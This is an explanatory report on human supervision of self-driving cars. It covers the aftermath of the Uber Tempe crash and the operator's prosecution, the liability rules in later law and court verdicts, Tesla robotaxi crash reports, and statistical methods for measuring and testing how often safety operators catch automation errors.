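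The recommendations have made little progress since. In April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still classed NHTSA's response to the two recommendations addressed to it as unacceptable and listed the two addressed to Arizona as awaiting a response. Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes NHTSA as relying on investigations and recalls. The agency had proposed several rules on automated vehicle technologies but finalised only one.

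Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| Subject | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Crew | One operator | Two, with the second also watching the road |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off while the ADS drove | On |
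| ADS emergency braking | One-second wait; no hard braking merely to reduce the impact | No wait; hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Predicting movement | Discarded earlier positions when the label changed | Keeps them, and expects people to cross between crosswalks |
| Cabin camera | Occasional review | Alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Safety management | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

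In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. The lower speed and the second operator are more reassuring because they help with errors that nobody has anticipated.

The NTSB also recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, which Uber expected to take until 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora before then. The board closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

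### The prosecution of the operator

The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors therefore had to decide, separately from the board's finding of probable cause, who, if anyone, had committed a crime.

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for charging Uber. She had taken over that part of the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, and she gave no detailed reasons in her letter. Uber did answer to members of Herzberg's family in civil law, through a private settlement reached within two weeks of the crash.

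In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to the programme and was reading work messages on her company phone. If that was true, Uber's way of communicating with its operators would be partly to blame for where she was looking.

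No jury tested this account, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed it. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly creating a substantial risk of death or injury. It does not require a death, so Vasquez could plead guilty without admitting that she caused Herzberg's.

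Vasquez and Uber fared differently partly because of how criminal law works. A prosecutor had video of one person looking away from the road, while the company's failures were spread over many decisions by engineers and managers, most of them made for some technical or commercial reason. A jury would find it much harder to blame a death on a braking limit, even though the limit affected every car in the fleet.

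### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases the equipment left its operators in a confusing situation, and public accounts then focused on the operators' errors.

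Much of the Tempe crash fits this description. Uber, not Vasquez, wrote the software that discarded Herzberg's movement, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and decided that she would work alone. It gave her a task that people are known to do badly and rarely checked how she did it. It also designed the car to leave emergencies to her without warning her when one began. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable except for its exact time and place. If he is right, punishing the operator who happened to be on duty does little to prevent the next crash.

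The opposing case is that Vasquez had a real duty and the means to carry it out. She was paid to watch the road, had completed at least three weeks of training, knew that Uber banned phones, and had a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Her lapse also differed from the ordinary decline in vigilance, which happens to people who are trying to pay attention. Elish's argument is strongest when the operator could not realistically have prevented the accident, and the NTSB's timeline suggests that an attentive operator probably could have prevented this one.

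A useful test is whether an attentive, properly trained person in the same seat would also have crashed. If so, the blame belongs mainly to whoever designed the arrangement. Some drivers in the Volvo experiment by Victor and colleagues crashed while watching the road because they trusted the car to avoid the obstacle. Prosecuting a safety driver for that kind of failure would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone, but prosecuting Vasquez was not, at least if she was watching the programme.

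The same test counts against Uber. If Vasquez had still been in the driver's seat but a manager had checked a sample of her recordings every week, the company would quite likely have discovered the problem before March 2018, since she was looking down for a third of the trip. Her breach of duty does not make the company any less to blame. It was fair that Vasquez had to answer for her part, but nobody at Uber had to answer publicly for the company's, and someone should have.

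A supervisor's fair share of responsibility also depends on the controls they have. An employer who gives the supervisor only a stop button or a remote link should accept more of the responsibility.

### How later law divides the liability

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by separating people who supervise a car from people who just sit behind the wheel. Under the Act, a car counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If the government has authorised the car's self-driving feature, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for the driving.

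| Situation under the Act | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| A person monitors the car and must intervene at once | That person, as the driver |
| An authorised feature is driving, with a user-in-charge | The authorised company |
| The car has asked the user-in-charge to take over, and the time allowed has run out | The user-in-charge |
| An authorised car drives with no user-in-charge | The authorised company, with a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the trip |

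The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to monitor the car. It prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the owner for failing to watch it. It also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government does not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. A pilot scheme opened in May 2026 as an early step.

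The United States has no equivalent national law, so juries often decide how to divide the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault.

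The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, the driver, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what it could do. By holding Tesla partly liable, the jury rejected the argument that McGee's obvious mistake was enough to clear the company.

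This was a civil case about an owner using driver assistance, so it would not have changed the criminal charge against a paid safety driver such as Vasquez. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, whereas a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty. One jury's division of fault also does not bind other courts. Tesla had said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

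## Testing whether the supervision works

Developers have to judge supervision before it fails, so they need to know the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous automation errors that the supervisor corrects in time. A correction counts only if it works, so an operator who sees a stalled truck and swerves into a cyclist has not caught the error.

Two invented test programmes show why a company has to measure the catch rate and can't infer it from a good record:

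| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | One per 1,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Catch rate | 99% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors with a supervisor | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| Uncaught errors without one | One per 1,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |

Both programmes leave the same number of errors uncaught, so nobody could tell them apart by counting crashes. The difference would appear only when the companies removed their supervisors, which multiplies the uncaught errors by

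1/(1 − catch rate)

or 100 for A and 10 for B. The better the supervision, the less a clean record shows about whether the car can drive alone.

### Seventeen crashes with a monitor on board

Companies must report a crash to NHTSA if an ADS was in use within 30 seconds of it and it caused certain kinds of damage or injury, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. Tesla filed 17 such reports for its robotaxis between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor on board. It withheld the descriptions as confidential until May 2026. Alvarez then sorted them into three groups:

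| Type of crash | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contact by another road user | 8 | Six of the Teslas were standing still; the other two were moving at 2 and 6 mph |
| Remote driving | 2 | The car hit a fence and a construction barricade |
| Contact while the ADS drove | 7 | The car hit a pole, a parked tow truck, a trailer hitch, a metal chain, a dog and, in two cases, a kerb |

A monitor can do almost nothing about a truck that drives into the back of a stationary car. The seven crashes in the last group are better evidence about supervision, although a monitor probably couldn't have prevented two of them. In one, the dog ran into the road, and the car had already slowed and steered away. In the other, one of the kerb crashes, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre and the car was pulling over.

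In the other five, the car hit something stationary. Four of these crashes happened at 6 mph or less, a speed at which a monitor who responds in one second and brakes hard can stop the car within about 3 metres. The monitors may have had more trouble seeing the object in time. The car scraped the tow truck with its left mirror, on the far side from a monitor in the passenger seat, and it was reversing when it hit the pole. These crashes show that having a monitor on board didn't prevent every error at low speed, but the errors were minor, so they don't show that the monitors would have missed a dangerous one.

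Neither Alvarez's version of the 17 narratives nor the one in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* mentions a monitor stopping the car or trying to. Monitors ask for remote help in two of the narratives, and a monitor reports pain afterwards in another. The two versions differ in their details, so the full federal filings may contain more. Tesla wrote the narratives to describe collisions and may not have thought a late button press worth recording.

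Companies don't report successful stops, so the 17 reports don't include the one in June 2025, when a monitor stopped a robotaxi short of a reversing UPS truck. Electrek conceded in *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* that monitors were preventing "an unknown number of crashes".

We can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many collisions the monitors prevented. Tesla would have filed the same 17 reports whether they had prevented five collisions like the ones with the five stationary objects or 495. If the monitors missed those five objects, they caught 50% of such errors in the first case and 99% in the second.

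The reports can also change after Tesla files them. Insurance Journal found that Tesla had described one July crash as causing only property damage, then added an injury and hospitalisation in December. This may have been an ordinary correction, because the monitor reported the pain later and NHTSA requires an update when a company learns more. Tesla also corrected two reports to remove airbag deployments and tows that had not happened. For the remote driver's collision with the fence, Electrek lists a second minor injury that the narrative does not mention. Anyone counting injuries should therefore use the latest version of each report and check the injury entry as well as the description.

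### Later reports and the argument about rates

Tesla's crash total had reached 43 by November 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. Remote employees were driving in five of the 43. *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (UA.News), which relays Electrek's analysis, gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph.

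The 29 mph crash happened in Dallas in September, when a robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal summary, in which one of the two riders alleged that they had sought medical care. This is apparently the driverless injury crash in Motorhead's September count. In October, Tesla claimed zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla may have had a reason to leave out the rider's allegation, since it is not a confirmed injury, but the claim means little unless the company explains what it counts.

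Both critics and supporters have drawn conclusions that these reports can't support. In February 2026, Electrek divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes reported by then and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) relayed Electrek's conclusion that the robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) instead used a national figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate look almost nine times as high as that of human drivers.

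EVXL compares every crash Tesla had to report, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police. This matters a great deal because people don't report many minor crashes to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated cars and estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo calculates that 43% of its own federally reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

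If 22% also held for Tesla, the 14 crashes would fall to about three, or one every 260,000 miles. Human drivers in the four cities that IIHS studied had one police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles, so the gap nearly disappears. This doesn't prove that the robotaxis drove as well as people. The 22% comes from other companies' reports, most of them filed under an older rule that covered more trivial incidents, so Tesla's true share could be higher. A count of three is also small enough that it could have been one or eight by chance. Monitors were on board, so the rate describes the car and its supervisor together.

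Tesla's cars seem to have crashed less often without monitors than with them. By Motorhead's figures, the driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. This doesn't show that the monitors caused crashes, since the driverless cars had newer software and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where the cars drove best. The mileages for the two groups also come from different sources.

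Short periods without a crash are also easy to misread. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) celebrated mid-June to mid-July, when other drivers caused both reported collisions, but Motorhead counts nine driverless crashes in August alone. Compton reported that in July Tesla also advertised 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, which was Tesla's own term. The blog Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have about a 35% chance of covering the same distance without a crash. The calculation assumes an average of one crash every 360,000 miles, so the expected number is 1.06 and the chance of none is e^(−1.06). Tesla would have needed nearly three times the distance without a crash to rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

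### NHTSA's 1,493 crashes

A larger dataset reduces the effect of chance but does not make up for missing mileage data. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an ADS had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The table covers the 1,437 crashes of light vehicles. The data for 2021 and 2025 each cover half a year, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

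| Year | Crashes | No safety driver | Safety driver, ADS engaged at impact | Safety driver, ADS deliberately disengaged | Safety driver, ADS otherwise not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 5% | 57% | 28% | 11% |
| 2022 | 148 | 14% | 66% | 13% | 8% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 2025 | 434 | 89% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The third column doesn't account for mileage, so it can't show whether removing safety drivers made the cars more dangerous. Espeland links the growing number of driverless crashes to growing mileage and makes no safety claim. If driverless cars have 89% of the crashes and drive 89% of the miles, they crash at the same rate per mile as the supervised ones. NHTSA doesn't have the mileage data to make that comparison, and it warns on its crash order page that it has not adjusted the counts for distance.

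The crashes after a deliberate disengagement deserve more attention, because the supervisor evidently acted and the crash still happened. Going by the percentages, there were about 90 of them. In some, the supervisor did nothing wrong. In one case, a car was backing toward the test vehicle, so the operator took over and reversed, but the other driver kept coming and hit the test vehicle.

The sideswipes look more worrying. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the test vehicle struck the other one in 8 of 24 cases after a deliberate disengagement, 1 of 30 with a safety driver on board and the ADS still engaged, and 8 of 242 with no safety driver. People may have taken over only when a collision was already close, or they may have steered into the next lane while avoiding something else, which is the danger that a stop-only control removes. The numbers are small and don't show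 which explanation is right, but a company can check its own recordings for both patterns.

### What disengagement counts leave out

Disengagements include interventions that prevented a crash, but the public data on them are limited. Companies testing in California have had to report them every year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The agency says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out Level 2 systems, testing in other states and cars operating under a deployment permit.

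Even within one company, the disengagement count mixes necessary interventions with needless ones and omits every error the operator missed. Suppose a fleet's software makes 100 dangerous errors a month. If attentive operators catch 90 of them and bored ones later catch 60, the reported disengagements fall by a third. This looks like better software to an investor, although uncaught errors have risen from 10 to 40.

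Disengagement records are still useful inside the company for finding events to investigate. If disengagements increase on the same route after a software update, there is good reason to look for a new fault.

The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including miles driven, failures of the driving system and hard braking. A braking event would count if the car slowed by at least 3 m/s, decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This is an improvement because the definition doesn't depend on the operator's opinion. It also gives companies a reason to encourage early, gentle interventions. But it would leave out the 25 mph streets where many robotaxis work, and it still wouldn't capture errors that nobody brakes for.

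### Making the car fail on purpose

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to cause errors and count how many the supervisor corrects. AVSC rules out deliberate faults on public roads, so these tests have to be done on a closed track. Engineers can introduce a fault, for instance by making the software ignore one stationary object, or stage a hazard that the software is known to handle badly. For Tesla, that hazard could be a chain across a car park entrance, with a strip of foam used in place of the chain. Tesla cars hit such chains in Austin in September 2025 and, as Electrek noted, in Dallas eight months later.

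The track test should resemble the job as closely as possible. Operators sit in their usual seat, with their usual control, and watch for as long as they would on the road. As in the long training sessions, most drives contain no fault, and some faults come late in the session. For safety, a second person with an independent brake stops the vehicle if the operator misses a fault.

Before the test starts, the company has to define what counts as catching a fault. A reasonable definition is that the car touches nothing and does not enter an occupied lane. The company also has to count needless stops, because an operator who stopped constantly would catch every fault but be useless in traffic. It should report slow drifts and sudden swerves separately, because they leave the operator very different amounts of time to react.

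The Volvo experiments by Victor and colleagues come close to such a test. In them, 28% of drivers crashed, which implies a catch rate of 72%. But some of those drivers didn't take the soft target seriously, whereas paid operators on a track know their employer is testing them and will probably watch more closely than usual. A track result is therefore best treated as the most the company can expect in normal operation.

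### Auditing ordinary drives

Video from ordinary drives shows how operators behave when they don't expect a test. When NHTSA investigated Autopilot, it examined 446 crashes in detail, using onboard video, event recorders and data logs. A company should review the same kinds of evidence from drives that ended well, which make up nearly all of its drives.

A small random sample can reveal a serious problem. Vasquez spent 34% of her last trip looking down toward the console. A reviewer who checked ten random moments from that trip would have had a 98% chance of seeing her look down at least once, and would have seen it three or four times on average. One glance might have been at the car's tablet, but three or four in ten would have justified watching the rest of the trip. The sample must be random, because operators soon learn if reviewers look only at drives that produced a complaint.

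Looking at the road doesn't guarantee a catch, so the company also needs to replay what the car did. For each takeover, engineers simulate the next few seconds without the intervention and ask whether the car would have hit something. They then search the remaining drives for dangerous errors that nobody corrected, such as running a red light at an empty junction. This gives

catch rate = errors corrected / (errors corrected + errors missed)

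If replay shows that 36 of 400 takeovers prevented a collision, and the search finds 4 uncorrected errors of similar severity, the catch rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The other 364 takeovers aren't counted.

Both numbers can be wrong. Replay requires guessing how other drivers would have reacted, so engineers should run each case several times with different reactions. The search is less reliable, especially if it uses the software that made the errors, because a car that failed to detect a cyclist will not log a near miss with one. If the search in this example found only half of the misses, the true rate would be 36 out of 44, or 82%. The company can check by having people watch a random sample of the video and comparing what they find with what the program found.

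### How many trials are enough

An operator who catches ten faults out of ten may simply have been lucky. Someone with a catch rate of only 80% would manage it about 11% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is above c with 95% confidence, a company that sees no misses needs at least

n = ln(0.05)/ln(c)

trials. For 95%, this comes to 59, because an operator who catches exactly 95% of faults has slightly less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row.

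| Claim about the catch rate | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials after each miss until the results look good, the confidence level no longer holds.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Giving one operator 59 faults in an afternoon tests only whether that operator can catch faults that come every few minutes. A better design spreads the trials over many operators, shifts and kinds of fault. If each trial takes an hour of watching, 59 trials take 59 hours, and any company that tests on public roads can spare that time to check its main safeguard.

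At 99.9%, the same design takes about 3,000 hours, and a single miss adds 1,700 more. The company would have to repeat much of this whenever it changed the car's behaviour or the operator's controls. Few developers could therefore ever produce the evidence for a safety argument that depends on supervisors catching 999 errors in 1,000. They would do better to slow the car down or keep it off the roads where it errs.

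### Before removing the operator

Waymo has by far the stronger public evidence that its cars can drive without a person on board. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of reported crashes and counted those that a reasonable person would have taken to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

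The comparison may even be biased against Waymo, because the researchers counted Waymo crashes that should have been reported but only those human crashes that were, and people fail to report around half. However, deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement, and Waymo supplied the mileage data. The company's own analysis also favours Waymo. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million miles to March 2026 and finds 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same places.

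The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A developer that has justified removing operators in one city therefore needs new evidence before removing them in another city or on faster roads. AutoGuide found no highway crash among Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports, but the driverless service has kept off highways, so the reports don't show how the cars would do there.

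Tesla's driverless record is much shorter, but outsiders can now begin to assess it. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about eight police-reportable crashes in 2 million miles. Tesla's cars did better only if fewer than about eight of the 24 driverless reports describe a police-reportable crash. Researchers could classify the crashes from the report narratives, as IIHS did, and preferably compare them with a human benchmark from the same streets.

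Waymo collected its driverless miles after removing its operators, so a newcomer can't have a comparable record before it removes its own. It can estimate one by replaying its supervised drives and counting the crashes that would have happened without an operator. If the replay finds no crashes, the company needs about 740,000 miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 4.06 crashes per million miles. If it finds one, the company needs about 1.17 million miles. Serious injuries are much rarer, so ruling out a higher rate of those takes far more driving. The evidence is weaker if the miles were driven on old software, and results from easy routes apply only to those routes.

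This is the minimum for ordinary driving, but Streetsblog USA points out that crash statistics miss some serious failures, such as cars blocking ambulances or passing school buses. It proposes that manufacturers identify situations in which the normal rules stop working, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and demonstrate what the car does in each. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on its first performance standards for automated vehicles, so such demonstrations could become compulsory. Until then, a developer can stage them on a track with the operator told not to help. If the operator has to step in, the car isn't ready to drive without one.

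The car also has to cope with its own faults. Engineers should disable a camera, cut the network connection and freeze the main computer, each at several speeds, and check that the car reaches a safe stop every time without a person's help. The 59-trial rule also applies to each kind of fault. An outside reviewer should see the failed trials as well as the successful ones, since a developer under pressure to launch can find reasons to exclude bad results.

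A developer that passes these tests should still start with a few cars on its slowest and best-known roads. It should write down in advance which events would bring the operators back, such as two crashes of the same kind or one crash that replay had failed to predict. Otherwise, the people who decided to remove the operators will have to judge after each crash whether their decision was wrong.
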